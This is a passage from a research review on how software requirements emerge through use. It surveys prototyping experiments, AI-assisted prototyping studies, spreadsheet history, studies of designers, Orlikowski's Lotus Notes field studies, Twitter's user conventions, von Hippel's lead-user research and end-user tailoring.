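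Project managers estimated how much of the final functionality existed when customers first saw a prototype and when they first received a beta version. A prototype could not work as a system; it might be a mock-up of the screens, for example. A beta was an incomplete but working version that customers could try in their own setting. On average, the teams had built 41% of the functionality by the first prototype and 77% by the first beta. One team released a beta with 34% of the functionality in place.

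Products tended to be better when customers saw them earlier. A combined measure of how early the two milestones came explained more than a third of the variation in quality. Early technical feedback, from the first time the team joined the modules, explained only about 15%. MacCormack and colleagues concluded that the developers understood the technology fairly well but not what customers required.

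Customers gave feedback on both prototypes and betas, but only the beta involved anything like real use. Quality had a correlation of −0.42 with the share of functionality built by the first prototype and −0.64 with the share built by the first beta, meaning that projects that had built less by either milestone tended to have higher quality. The stronger correlation for the beta is what one would expect if trying a product reveals requirements that looking at a mock-up does not. With only 29 projects, however, the difference between the correlations could easily be chance.

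The benefit of an early beta may also have had little to do with emergent requirements. One company gave the researchers data on a project it considered successful and another it considered poorly executed. The "successful" project had kept to its original design, while the "poorly executed" one had changed constantly as the market developed and rivals launched features that customers came to expect. The outside experts rated the "poorly executed" project higher for quality, and it had also used fewer resources relative to its complexity. But a rival's new feature is a change in the outside world, like the privacy law in the email example, and a flexible team can respond to such changes even if it learns nothing from its own users.

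Another problem Kwan and Berry raise is that the managers had to recall how complete their products had been, with no standard way to measure it. Good teams may also be better both at releasing early and at everything else.

*Product-Development Practices That Work*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on the same research, adds that early release was not associated with lower productivity, although one might have expected teams to lose time by throwing away early work. The article also says that market research on browser features would have achieved little in early 1996, because most people "would have had no clue what a browser was meant to do". The data can't distinguish people who might have recognised a good feature on seeing it from those who might have wanted it only after months of browsing.

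In 2003, MacCormack and three other colleagues published a study of another 29 projects, which Kwan and Berry summarise. Early prototyping was associated with higher productivity and fewer customer-reported defects in the year after release. A more complete requirements specification was also associated with higher productivity, but this link disappeared when the researchers took other practices into account. Prototyping may have made up for incomplete specifications, but Kwan and Berry complain that the researchers did not explain their statistics well enough for anyone to check this.

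### A second careful pass

Berry and Wing's explanation is that the final version is the second time somebody has carefully thought through the problem, which would explain much of this without any contribution from users. But the first pass has to be in a formal language that a computer can check, because people easily skip over gaps in their own reasoning, whereas a compiler or a theorem prover will reject them. Berry and Wing would therefore expect little from a hasty prototype or a specification in ordinary prose.

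They consider the UCLA and Alavi evidence not strictly applicable to their claim. The specifications in those studies did not have to be checkable by computer, and neither study followed a prototype through to a second, production version. Their own evidence is a list of successful projects, and they call their conclusions conjectures.

Two cases in Kwan and Berry's survey suggest that developers can learn a lot without showing anyone a prototype. In an experiment at British Aerospace, two teams specified a security gateway, and one of them also described parts of it in a mathematical notation. That team sent the customer about 60 questions, compared with 40 from the other team. Judging by the published percentages, around 19 of its questions concerned data, compared with 4 from the other team, and around 8 concerned exceptional conditions, compared with 3. The engineers thought of these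 questions while writing the specification, and such questions can uncover unstated requirements.

The other case is a control system for a national power plant network. A shortage of money delayed the programming twice, and each time the analysts revised the specification while they waited. During the first revision, they realised that the original specification would have led to a disastrous project. The system stayed within budget but went live almost six months late.

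In a third case, a written specification worked well partly because the customer had already used prototypes. Berry was the customer for a drawing program called WD-Pic, and had the student who was developing it keep revising its user's manual, which served as the specification. The requirements took nearly five months instead of the planned two and went through eleven versions, but the programming took less than half the time planned, and the student finished on schedule after ten months. Kwan and Berry point out that Berry knew exactly what he wanted because he had used prototypes by earlier students.

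Berry and Wing's account has a similar weakness. They admit that some of their second versions existed because people had discovered or requested improvements to the first. In those projects, the second version reflected new requirements as well as more careful thought.

Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009), in *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, tested the value of iteration more directly. They gave participants a short time to complete a design task and allowed only some of them to iterate. Those who iterated did better, and newcomers to the task who iterated did as well as experienced participants who did not. Iteration can apparently substitute for experience, as Berry and Wing would predict.

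Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the UCLA experiment with an added group that builds a prototype, shows it to nobody and then builds the final program. If this group did as well as the teams that demonstrated their prototypes, the reviewers' reactions would have added little.

### Counting requirements, and prototypes made with AI

Ease-of-use scores are only an indirect sign that a team has discovered a requirement, so it would also help to count the requirements themselves. *Loud and Interactive Paper Prototyping in Requirements Elicitation* (2018) counted them for student teams that showed clients interfaces drawn on paper. Ten teams, or 20%, added new functions as a result, and in seven teams the client revised existing ones. Half of the teams changed requirements for qualities such as intuitiveness and user-friendliness. One team had planned to display live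 data continuously until the client explained that the display should start only after someone pressed a record button.

The client in that example may have known this all along and could perhaps have said so if asked directly, in which case the requirement was unstated. The counts therefore probably mix unstated requirements with recognised ones. Without a comparison group, they also can't show how many of the changes a written description would have prompted.

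Counting the requirements that arise during use takes longer. Zelkowitz's *Data Collection and Evaluation for Experimental Computer Science Research* described a plan to do this at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in the 1980s. Scientists would use a prototype of a flight research system in real experiments. The researchers would record how often the scientists used each feature and how often they worked around the prototype to get something it lacked. If a workaround became common only after several months, that would suggest the requirement arose from use.

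Recent experiments have mostly asked whether AI helps people make prototypes. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, participants had 45 minutes to design screens from a short written description, some with an AI tool called GUIDE and others without it. Online workers rated how well the results met the requirements, and gave the GUIDE prototypes an average of 7.4 against 4.7 for the others. There were only 11 participants. (The paper puts six of them in the GUIDE group and five in the other, but its averages of prototypes per person work only if the numbers are the other way round.)

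*AI Prototyper* (2026) had a very similar result. Ten professionals rated prototypes on a nine-point scale without knowing who had made them, and gave the AI-assisted ones 7.6 for meeting requirements, against 4.8 for the manual ones. The professionals also rated unfinished work, so part of the gap may reflect speed. In both experiments, the raters judged how well a prototype met requirements that somebody had already stated. The results show that AI makes it much quicker to give users a prototype to look at, but they don't show whether users learn more about what they want from seeing it.

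Some companies already prototype this quickly with customers. Three practitioners interviewed for *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) described using AI to prototype parts of a user interface. Product owners, who decide what a development team should build, can generate a working web page in a chat window during a meeting and change it as the customer talks. The customer can then reject an example within minutes of asking for it, whereas the UCLA course leaders waited until week 5.

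The quality of the examples also matters. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) had people evaluate five interface prototypes made with AI tools and five made by humans. If AI prototypes do tend to be conventional, customers may accept a familiar design without seeing a less obvious one they would have preferred.

*Lost in Code Generation* (2025) identifies a different risk, that people who generate software with AI may release it too early or believe they have settled questions that nobody has considered. The engineers who built traditional prototypes generally knew which shortcuts they had taken. Many of those using AI are not experts and cannot tell, and their software looks and behaves more like a finished product than older prototypes did.

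Comparing AI-generated prototypes with hand-built ones would be another way to test Berry and Wing's explanation. Someone who generates a prototype from two sentences has not thought the problem through carefully even once. If prototyping works because developers think carefully about the problem, AI prototypes should improve the final product much less than hand-built ones. If it works because users react to the prototype, AI prototypes should help about as much, and teams could show users many more of them.

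## Design histories and studies of designers: how tasks and tools change each other

Product histories cover years, much longer than the prototype experiments, so they can show what people began to do with a tool once they had it and what they asked for next.

### The task–artifact cycle

In 1991 John Carroll, Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson, three researchers at IBM, described what they called the task–artifact cycle. An artifact is anything people make and use, such as a program. The cycle goes like this:

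1. People's existing tasks set the requirements for a new tool.
2. The tool makes some activities easier and others harder, so people change what they do.
3. The changed tasks set new requirements, and designers build the next tool to meet them.

Hertzum, in *Project Designs for Student Design Projects*, explains why it is hard to skip a round of the cycle in which tasks and tools change each other. Users understand their tasks through the tools they currently have, so in interviews they find it hard to ask for much beyond fixes to those tools. The tools designers already know likewise shape what they think the users' tasks are. Hertzum's claim that current tools "determine" how users understand their tasks is too strong, because if it were true, nobody could invent a new kind of tool.

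*Theoretical Foundation for Research in Communication using Information and Communication Technology Devices* (2013), a review of healthcare research, goes further and describes a virtually endless spiral in which "requirements never stabilize". The history of the spreadsheet supports the existence of this cycle more strongly than the claim that requirements never stabilize.

### Two turns of the spreadsheet

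Before 1979, a spreadsheet was a large sheet of ruled paper, and anyone who changed one figure in a budget had to recalculate every total that depended on it. Levy's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* describes how Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard, had the idea of a word processor for figures. His teachers thought this was a waste of time because managers already had secretaries, accountants and data-processing staff to do their sums. Bricklin and his programmer friend Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple personal computer in late 1979. Frankston explains in *Implementing VisiCalc* that they modelled it on a paper grid laid out on a table so that nothing would surprise the user. The main requirements, to keep the familiar grid and redo the sums, had come from the paper task.

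The task then changed to exploring many versions of a plan, often without an accountant. A manager could lower next year's sales growth from 5% to 3%, see the effect on profit within seconds, and try 4%. On paper, each trial might have taken an hour, so few people tried many. The new task brought new requirements. One was a chart that the program could redraw whenever the figures changed, which would have been of little use to someone who drew a single chart from the final figures. Another was the macro, a stored series of commands that the program can repeat. Someone who produced the same report every month in VisiCalc had to press the same keys each time, and nobody could have asked for a way to store those keystrokes until people were using the program. Lotus 1-2-3, released in 1983, had both charts and macros, and Winograd, in *The Spreadsheet*, says that it quickly surpassed VisiCalc.

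In the second turn, people kept their spreadsheets for longer and worked on them together. Nardi and Miller interviewed spreadsheet users for *Twinkling lights and nested loops* and found that people with different levels of programming skill and business knowledge had worked together on nearly all the spreadsheets in the workplaces they studied. *The spreadsheet interface* describes Jennifer, who had a responsible accounting job at a technology firm. After about five years, she could link separate spreadsheets and write simple macros, but had not yet learned to repeat an operation over a group of cells.

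The new task was to check and maintain a model that somebody else had partly written. This required users to see which cells a figure depends on, and Microsoft Excel can now show this with arrows. Readers of a paper grid had no reason to ask for this, because a paper grid has no formulas hidden behind its numbers. The order of events is less certain here because people could share VisiCalc models too, and the interviews don't show when the sharing began.

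Another reason for caution is that computers also improved between 1979 and 1983. Winograd notes that the capacity of the available machines limited how much VisiCalc could display. Some customers may have wanted built-in charts from the start but had to wait for a computer that could handle them.

Whether a requirement is new also depends on how one words it. "Store my keystrokes and repeat them" was a new requirement, created by use. The broader need, "spare me from doing the same thing every month", was surely familiar to any clerk with a paper ledger and was at most unstated.

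People also used VisiCalc for jobs that other software already did. Shorb (1983), in *System Dynamics by Visicalc*, tested it for simulating systems that change over time, which specialists did in the DYNAMO language. VisiCalc could support most of DYNAMO's features, though setting up a model took care and was somewhat inconvenient. Shorb thought a spreadsheet might still sometimes be the better choice because so many decision makers already had one. The requirements for simulation existed before VisiCalc, but VisiCalc changed who might want to run a simulation and in which program.

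The spreadsheet's basic grid has hardly changed since VisiCalc, whose underlying model Winograd calls "exceptionally durable". Spreadsheets today still have rows and columns of cells that update automatically. Some requirements evidently stabilise even while people keep finding new uses for the tool.

Users no longer have to wait for a software company's next product when their work reveals a new requirement. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) describes an expert who starts with the smallest tool that does real work. Whenever the tool fails in practice, the expert works out what the job requires and has AI systems repair it. The evidence is a single case in which the main user was also the tool's author, so nobody had to explain new requirements to a separate developer.

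### Carroll and Rosson's scenarios and claims

In 1992 Carroll and Rosson proposed that designers think ahead in the cycle by describing a tool through the scenarios of use it supports and writing down the claims about users that are built into it. A scenario is a short story about someone doing a particular task. A claim is a hypothesis that a feature of the tool will have certain good or bad consequences for the person in the story. Designers make such assumptions whether or not they write them down. According to an abstract reproduced in Glassman Lab's *Theory in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)*, Carroll and Kellogg had argued in 1989 that designs typically embody many separate psychological claims.

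Rosson and Carroll (1995), in *Integrating Task and Software Development for Object-Oriented Applications*, later applied the method to a program for storing bibliographic references. One scenario involved adding a particular conference paper to the collection. They considered letting the user give each reference a personal nickname, and recorded claims for and against this. A nickname based on the user's own experience might be more meaningful than a standard label, but people are often bad at inventing names, and might forget a quirky one and waste time searching.

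They wrote the software alongside the scenarios, and each kept changing the other. Their first description of a conference paper left out the conference's date and place. They noticed the gap when they reached a scenario about formatting, because some reference styles include those details. This requirement was merely unstated, and anyone who asked what the styles contain would have found it.

The structure of the program also suggested a possible new task. Authors rarely cite a whole volume of conference proceedings, so volumes had not appeared in the analysis of users' tasks. While building the software, Rosson and Carroll decided to store facts about a volume separately from facts about each paper in it. They then saw, before the program had any users, that someone could correct the volume's details while working on any one of its papers.

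Writing a scenario can therefore help a designer predict a requirement, though not confirm it, in a way that an interview cannot. In the email example, a designer might have written a scenario in which the assistant had already sorted the morning's messages, asked what the manager would do with the spare hour, and guessed that the manager would want drafted replies.

A designer can make many such predictions, but the method doesn't show which will come true. The claims about nicknames point in opposite directions, and only use could show which matters more. Rosson and Carroll call the claims designers' "current best guesses". They also say that some kinds of scenario, such as a user trying to understand an unexpected response, emerge only when the system is fairly detailed. The method may help a designer predict one turn ahead, but predicting the second turn means starting from tasks that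 are themselves guesses.

The bibliography program was also an easy test, because Rosson built it and Carroll, one of the inventors of the method, acted as the user. They report no long period of use afterwards, so their account doesn't show whether people would take up the predicted tasks or want something that no scenario had included.

### Designers who change the problem

Design researchers reached a similar idea by watching designers at work. In 1996 Mary Lou Maher and two colleagues proposed a model of design as co-evolution, a term from biology for species that adapt to each other. Their model has a problem space, which contains possible requirements, and a solution space, which contains possible designs. A promising design can change the problem, whereas in an ordinary search the problem stays fixed while the designer looks for an answer.

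Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, compared this model with the behaviour of nine industrial designers with 5 to 20 years' experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, thinking aloud while cameras recorded them. When a designer asked about a topic such as materials or passengers' opinions, the researchers handed over a prepared information sheet on it. Five design teachers later scored the results.

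The sheets mentioned in several places that newspapers were a nuisance. They made up 40% of the contents of the bins, and the cleaners complained about collecting them. All nine designers had the idea of keeping newspapers separate, and all nine thought it was original. Dorst and Cross describe the process in this order, where P is the problem, S is the solution and the numbers mark successive versions:

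P(t) → P(t+1) → S(t+1) → S(t+2) → P(t+2)

A designer starts from the brief, P(t), and notices that newspapers cause much of the trouble, P(t+1). That suggests keeping them out of the bin, S(t+1), perhaps with a rack on its side, S(t+2). The designer then goes back to the brief and sees the job differently, possibly as collecting newspapers and litter separately, P(t+2).

This is weaker evidence for late requirements than it looks. The complaints about newspapers were on the sheets from the start, and 21 students given the same assignment in an earlier study all had the same idea. A careful reader could apparently infer the requirement from the sheets without building anything.

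In a better example, one designer thought after 26 minutes of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then realised that the train already had a disposal system of a kind, its toilets. The designer asked for information, was shocked to learn that the toilets emptied straight onto the track, and made changing that a goal too. The brief hadn't mentioned toilets, and the designer thought of them only by considering a solution. The finished design received the highest score for creativity, 7.6 out of 10, and the second-highest overall.

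Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, sorted the same nine designers' statements into eight activities, with a ninth category for remarks about strategy, and counted how often one kind of statement followed another. Only 0.7% of these changes went straight from generating a solution to identifying a requirement or constraint, compared with 12.4% that went from gathering information to identifying one. But another 3.0% went from generating a solution to gathering information, the route the designer took from the hole in the floor to the toilets. The counts don't show how often that route led to a new requirement.

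Kruger and Cross had expected the designers who concentrated on solutions to identify few requirements. But those three designers identified an average of 41, compared with 36 for the three who concentrated on the problem. Kruger and Cross suggest that working on solutions may have revealed related requirements. With only three people in each group, though, the gap could easily reflect individual differences.

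Co-evolution occurs in design teams at work as well as in individuals in a laboratory. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that it occurred regularly in a design team's practice, was often started by the team leader, and was associated with expressions of uncertainty.

However, these people were all designers, and the nine in the laboratory never met a passenger or built a working bin. When they changed "the problem", they changed their own view of what the railway needed. No passenger had asked for better toilets, and the designer wanted to check with the railway that this reading of the assignment was acceptable. The studies therefore support Swartout and Balzer's point that work on a solution can suggest new requirements, but they don't show that using a system creates new requirements.

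### How to tell whether a task has changed

Product histories do involve users, but historians tend to choose products that succeeded. Few people would write the history of a business program that its buyers abandoned after a month, or of one that they used for ten years to do the same work as before. A fairer test would trace whether and how each business program released for the Apple in 1980 changed its buyers' work. Hindsight is also a problem. Winograd remarks that the computer spreadsheet now seems an obvious idea, and a historian who knows that macros came later can easily find an earlier task that seems to lead to them.

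The cycle also needs a definition of a changed task that some cases could fail to meet. Every program changes its users' tasks if pressing keys instead of writing with a pencil counts as a change, but hardly any program does if the task is "managing the company's money". Researchers would have to choose how much detail to use in describing tasks before they looked at the results.

To find out whether a spreadsheet changes the task of budgeting, researchers could record who prepares a firm's budget, how many versions that person works out and which decisions depend on the figures, both before the firm installs the program and for two years afterwards. If the same accountant still prepares two versions for the same meeting, only faster, and asks for nothing except fewer crashes, the task hasn't changed. If managers now work out forty versions themselves, it has. Researchers could then look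 at a similar firm without the program to see whether managers were taking over the budget anyway.

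## Field studies of people using technology in unplanned ways

Field researchers spend months in a workplace after a new tool arrives, watching and interviewing the people who use it. They often find that users have adapted the tool for purposes its designers did not plan, which researchers call appropriation. Dourish (2003), in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, uses the word more broadly, for all the ways people fit a technology into their work, whether or not they change its settings. For example, someone who emails themselves a reminder is using the inbox as a to-do list without changing anything in the program.

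### Three accounts of appropriation

*Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use* (DeSanctis and Poole, 1994) sets out adaptive structuration theory, which researchers have applied mainly to software for groups. According to this theory, designers build social rules and resources into a program, such as a voting procedure or a display that everyone in a meeting can see. Designers also expect people to use the program in certain ways, and these expectations are roughly what the theory calls the program's "spirit". A group can appropriate the program faithfully, in line with the design, or unfaithfully.

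Suppose a company buys anonymous voting software so that junior staff can disagree safely. One team votes before anyone speaks, while in another the manager announces a decision and then calls a vote to confirm it. The theory predicts that the two teams will get different results from the same software, with the first team's results closer to what the designers expected.

Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, objects that the rules and resources are not in the software. Rules come into being when people use a tool repeatedly in a particular way, and she calls the resulting pattern a technology-in-practice. A voting procedure that nobody uses, for example, doesn't govern anyone. In *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski*, she connects this view with growing up in South Africa under apartheid, a structure that existed only because people enacted it every day.

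Orlikowski describes three possible outcomes. People may hardly use the new tool and carry on as before (inertia), use it to do their existing work better (application), or substantially alter how they work (change). She links these outcomes to what the tool can do, how well people understand it and what their organisation rewards. The prediction is rather loose, because it generalises from six patterns of use at three companies and she adds that users can always choose to do otherwise.

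Dourish asks what makes a program easy for people to adapt to their own purposes. With colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, he developed Placeless Documents, a system built to be modified, in which each person could label and organise the same documents differently. A purchase order might mean a new computer to one employee, a budget item to the manager and an installation job to the technicians. Dourish concludes that people can adapt a program more easily if it supports several views of the same information, shows them the consequences of their actions and lets each application handle sharing in its own way. But the system's developers were among its main users, and they could cope with more complexity than most people.

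It isn't clear from any of these accounts which kind of requirement will emerge. Requirements can emerge even when people use a system as intended. People who bought VisiCalc to recalculate budgets, for example, came to want macros. Unfaithful use is still an obvious place to look, because the users evidently want something that the designers didn't plan.

### Lotus Notes in a consulting firm

Orlikowski studied two workplaces that used Lotus Notes, a program released in 1989 that combined email with shared databases and let users build their own applications. *Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) describes its arrival at a large consulting firm she calls Alpha. The firm's chief information officer wanted consultants to share their expertise, and had Notes installed as quickly as possible, without pilots. He was in effect counting on appropriation, because he believed that people would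 "drift into new ways of doing things" if the technology was compelling enough.

The study covered one large office from February to June 1991, beginning before Notes was installed. Orlikowski conducted 91 interviews with staff in that office, at headquarters and in the technology group, and observed meetings and training classes. Many consultants had little idea what Notes was for, and one asked whether it was a new version of the spreadsheet 1-2-3. They adopted the email, but most treated Notes as a personal tool, and Orlikowski found no new uses that the consultants had started themselves.

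Orlikowski attributes this partly to poor training and partly to the firm's incentives. Consultants had to charge nearly all their hours to clients and couldn't charge for learning Notes. They were also competing for a few promotions, so anyone who put their expertise in a shared database risked giving away an advantage. When she shadowed half a dozen managers and partners after their training, they used Notes for an average of two minutes a day.

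Alpha's technology staff also had Notes, and they used it to solve technical problems together. They didn't have to bill clients or compete for promotion the way the consultants did. This comparison is good evidence that the software alone doesn't determine how people use it. It is weaker evidence that incentives explain the difference, because the technology staff also understood Notes far better.

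Five months may also have been too short to see new uses develop. Orlikowski warns that she saw only the first stage of a longer process, and that the consultants might find new uses later. But some could already state requirements for sharing their work. They wanted to control who could read it and to know who was reading it, because a colleague in another city might rely on advice that was wrong or out of date. In this report's terms, these were unstated requirements that an interview brought out.

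### A tracking system that changed a department

In *Evolving with Notes*, Orlikowski (1995) found much more change at a software company she calls Zeta. Its support specialists answered technical questions by telephone, and a typical question took several hours of research. In 1992 their department used Notes to build a system for tracking customers' calls. A manager recalled that the goal was basically to replace an awkward older database and "provide more value".

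Other researchers had followed the pilots in 1992. Orlikowski's follow-up study ran from July to December 1994 and included 37 interviews. She also sat with specialists while they took calls and read the department's records. The managers had planned two changes, that specialists would document every step of their work on a call and that managers would monitor it. Several other changes were unplanned.

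Everyone could now see everyone else's open calls, so specialists began browsing them and adding suggestions, whereas before they had usually helped only when a colleague asked. The managers then saw that they could divide the work differently, and they put junior specialists on the phones, each with a senior partner who could take over difficult calls. But many juniors kept the difficult calls, because they wanted to learn from them or didn't want to burden their partners. So the managers appointed a senior specialist in each group to watch the incoming calls and reassign them where necessary.

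A few senior specialists also copied sample problems from the tracking system into a training database. New staff who practised on it were ready to take customers' calls after five or six weeks instead of the usual eight.

Orlikowski and Hofman, in *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, distinguish emergent changes, which arise along the way, from opportunity-based changes, which people introduce in response to an opportunity, event or breakdown. By these definitions, the browsing seems to be an emergent change and the training database an opportunity-based one. Either kind can lead to an emergent requirement.

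It is harder to tell which of these requirements arose from use. The department had presumably always wanted to train people faster, but nobody could have asked to use thousands of detailed call histories for training until specialists had written them. The system held about 4,000 records in December 1992 and 35,000 two years later.

The department had also grown from 10 specialists in 1990 to 50, and a manager said calls had roughly doubled in the past year. A department growing that fast might have needed senior partners and someone to reassign calls whatever software it used. Orlikowski had no similar department without Notes to compare it with.

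### How a habit becomes a requirement

An unplanned use starts as a convenience. One person notices that the tool can do something useful, and colleagues copy the idea. They then organise other work around it and may forget, or never learn, the old way of doing the job. After that, removing the feature counts as a failure, even if it was never in the specification.

The dependence was obvious at Zeta when a server failed and specialists couldn't search old calls for about two days. Search was a planned feature, but nobody had planned for people to rely on it so heavily. Specialists estimated that they resolved between 35% and 75% of calls just by searching the records. During the outage, newer staff, some of whom had never worked without the search, came out of their offices not knowing what to do. More experienced colleagues suggested opening the manual and running some tests, a method they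 had used before.

The training database could have become a requirement in the same way. When the managers bought Notes, they did not ask for staff to be able to copy records into such a database, but they would probably have reported a defect if a later version had prevented it.

Twitter, which opened to the public in July 2006, built several features from conventions its users had started. It began without a reply feature. By November 2006, users were putting @ before someone's name to show whom they were addressing, and in May 2007 the company built replies into the site. In August 2007 Chris Messina, a designer and early user, proposed marking topics with the # sign. People used #sandiegofire to follow the Californian wildfires that October, but Twitter didn't turn hashtags into links until July 2009. Users also passed on other people's posts by copying them and adding "RT" and the author's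 name. Twitter announced its own version in August 2009 and began to release a retweet button in November.

As with VisiCalc's macros, the broader needs existed before the product. People had long addressed each other by name in online chat rooms, and some chat systems already used # to mark a channel. Twitter's users created shared conventions, which led to more specific requirements. For example, once thousands of people were typing #sandiegofire, it made sense to want a link that collected all their posts.

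Twitter had watched users retweet by hand for years, but it still misjudged what they valued in the habit and learned from their reaction to its retweet button. Copying a post by hand used up some of the 140 characters and let people alter the author's words. The button solved both problems but left no room for a comment, which people could add when they typed "RT" themselves. Many complained, and some kept copying posts by hand. In April 2015 Twitter introduced a way to retweet with a comment.

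### Uses that somebody has to prevent

As Zeta's call records became more valuable, other departments asked to read them. The support managers worried that a salesperson would treat a specialist's rough notes as a guaranteed answer, or that someone would blame a specialist for an early wrong guess. They gave access only to individuals they trusted and sent extracts to some of the others. The users' guide warned in red that anyone whose use of the system harmed the support department would lose access immediately.

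This was a requirement to prevent something, and it emerged because the system was useful, since few people would have wanted to read the old, incomplete database. But Zeta's managers could perhaps have stated it earlier if someone had asked, because Alpha's consultants raised very similar worries in their first months with Notes, before they had shared much.

The specialists sometimes misused the records too. A senior colleague complained that some, when under pressure, would find several possible solutions and tell the customer to try them all without first testing any themselves. More careful specialists checked whether a customer had confirmed that a solution worked, and learned the codes that showed who had written each record. These workarounds suggest that the system needed a clearer way to mark reliable answers. Orlikowski also found that specialists censored what they wrote because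 managers and colleagues could read it, so giving more people access might have made the records less informative.

Preventing an unwanted use can be difficult once people have formed a habit. Before the November 2020 American election, Twitter tried to slow the spread of misleading posts by prompting people to add a comment when they retweeted. It dropped the prompt that December, after finding that many of the comments were only one word long.

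### How often users adapt what they have

Orlikowski's studies explain in detail how new uses take hold, but they cover only two companies, too few to show how common such uses are. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, has spent decades trying to measure how often users innovate. In 1976 he published a study of 111 innovations in scientific instruments. Of those that offered a significant improvement, users had invented, built and tested about 80% before any manufacturer did.

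That figure is the share of successful innovations that came from users, not the share of users who innovate. Von Hippel's 2005 book *Democratizing Innovation* brings together several surveys of how many users innovate. About 10% of people who received catalogues of outdoor equipment had developed or modified such products for their own use, compared with 38% of the members of four extreme sports clubs. Both groups probably included many enthusiasts. A more representative survey of 1,173 British adults, which von Hippel and two colleagues published in 2012, found that 6.1% had created or modified a consumer product in the previous three years.

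Von Hippel calls the people most worth studying "lead users". They have a need well before most of the market does, and would benefit greatly from meeting it. In 1988 Glen Urban and von Hippel reported a survey of 136 users of software for designing circuit boards. About a quarter had built their own system, including more than 80% of those identified as lead users but only 1% of the others. Urban and von Hippel then worked with a few lead users to develop an idea for a new system, and most of the other users who evaluated it preferred it to the systems on sale.

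This result complicates the claim that some requirements emerge only through use. A few people with more demanding work may already know they need a feature that most customers will want only after years of use. A company could then learn about the feature from those people instead of waiting for everyone else to want it. But the lead users had discovered their own needs by working with earlier tools.

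The surveys also miss a lot of appropriation because they count only products that people created or modified. They would include a rebuilt bicycle but not an inbox used as a to-do list.

Larger field studies can measure appropriation across many groups. *Teams and technology Interactions over time* (2000) tested predictions from adaptive structuration theory on 47 teams at an energy company. It tracked the teams' use of technology and asked how well they thought they coordinated. *Advancing the Theory of Adaptive Structuration* describes a questionnaire that measures how faithfully people believe they have used a system. Neither measure counts new requirements, and people may believe their use is faithful because they never learned what the designers intended.

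As with product histories, successes are more likely to be recorded than failures. Histories of Twitter nearly always mention Messina's hashtag but rarely mention the slash markers he promoted in 2009, such as "/via" to credit a source, which never became nearly as popular. Anyone who studied only the features that Twitter adopted would greatly overestimate how often a user's invention becomes a requirement.

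Zeta was not a random choice, because earlier researchers had already judged its introduction of Notes a success. But researchers who stay long enough can still record ideas that stall. Some of Zeta's specialists hoped to publish cleaned-up call records so that customers could look up answers themselves. At the end of 1994 the plan had made no progress because nobody had time to edit the records.

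## Trials of systems that users can change themselves

Zeta's support department could build its own tracking system because Lotus Notes let customers create applications. Some designers plan a whole system around the changes its users will want to make. They accept that their list of requirements is incomplete, leave part of the design open and give users the means to finish it. Researchers use the term "tailoring" for changes that users make to a system's behaviour after delivery.

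Users who can't change a system themselves have to ask the developers for a change and wait. Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Malleable software*, argue that one central team can't meet everyone's needs, and that trying to would bloat the product. Good teams therefore decline most requests, and someone with a rare need may never get a feature that would take an afternoon to add.

### Four ways to change a program

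The skill that tailoring requires varies enormously. The manager with the email assistant might change it in any of these ways:

- **Settings** are choices that the developers prepared in advance. To stop acknowledgements going out at weekends, the manager only has to find the right box and tick it.
- **Macros** would let the manager record the steps for filing an invoice and replay them, but the manager has to notice when an invoice doesn't fit.
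- **Components** are ready-made pieces, such as a translation plug-in. Installing one is easy, but making two work together requires some idea of what each passes to the other.
- **End-user programming** means writing new instructions, from a spreadsheet formula to ordinary code. The manager has to break the job into exact steps and find the mistakes.

The boundary between tailoring software and ordinary use is unclear. *Supporting Collaborative Tailoring*, a thesis on how colleagues adapt software together, points out that even changing a document's font could count as either.

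### Meta-design and its three stages

*Meta-Design* (Fischer and Giaccardi, 2004) gives the most developed version of this approach. Meta-design means creating the technical and social conditions in which users can go on designing the system. Developers have to guess at "design time" how people will use the system, and users discover at "use time" where those guesses were wrong. Fischer and Giaccardi therefore want developers to "underdesign". This doesn't save developers any work, because they also have to build the tools for changing the system.

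In *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, a paper from the University of Colorado, Fischer and Reeves (1992) argue that people who don't know what a complex system offers cannot completely specify what they want from it, so they have to build up the specification bit by bit.

The group's example is the Envisionment and Discovery Collaboratory, which combines physical objects with computer simulation so that people can work on a design problem together. The group had studied why planners don't use the game SimCity for real cities. Players can change how its buildings look, but they can reduce crime only by adding police stations, not by spending more on social services. One aim of the Collaboratory was to create a version of SimCity that users could extend.

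Fischer and Giaccardi say that the Collaboratory follows a cycle of seeding, evolutionary growth and reseeding. Suppose that residents use it to plan their neighbourhood:

1. **Seeding.** Developers and future users build a starting version, as complete as they can make it. It includes a map and a rule that links crime to police stations.
2. **Evolutionary growth.** The residents work on their own problem and add what they need, without the developers. One group adds a youth centre that reduces crime. Another adds a sports club, with a different rule for the same effect.
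3. **Reseeding.** The additions start to get in each other's way, so the developers return. They and the residents decide what is worth keeping, and merge the centre and the club into one general kind of social service. This becomes the seed for the next round.

Fischer and Giaccardi postulate that long-lived systems must alternate between unplanned growth and deliberate tidying. They compare three interactive art projects and credit only one, an online community called SITO, with all three stages of their model. People who make pictures together for pleasure may be more willing to look after a shared system than people who run a payroll.

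Incomplete requirements don't show that users should make the changes, since developers can also keep revising a system after people have begun to use it, as they do under Extreme Programming. The case for meta-design depends on users knowing their own problems better than anyone they could explain them to, and on the changes being easy enough for them to make. Fischer and Giaccardi accept that people who care mainly about their own work will produce tools of a different quality from a professional's.

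### Buttons at a Xerox laboratory

Allan MacLean and colleagues tried to make systems easy for users to change. In 1990 they described Buttons, a system they had developed with a group of users at EuroPARC, Xerox's research centre in Cambridge, England. A button was an on-screen object that ran code when pressed.

MacLean's team thought that most systems present users with a cliff, where choosing settings is easy but doing anything more requires learning to program. They wanted a gentle slope, on which each small increase in power requires only a little more learning. Their slope had nine techniques in all. As Litt and colleagues describe it, a beginner could move a button or change its colour, then edit the values it used, then put together a simple interface, and only at the top write new code in the programming language Lisp.

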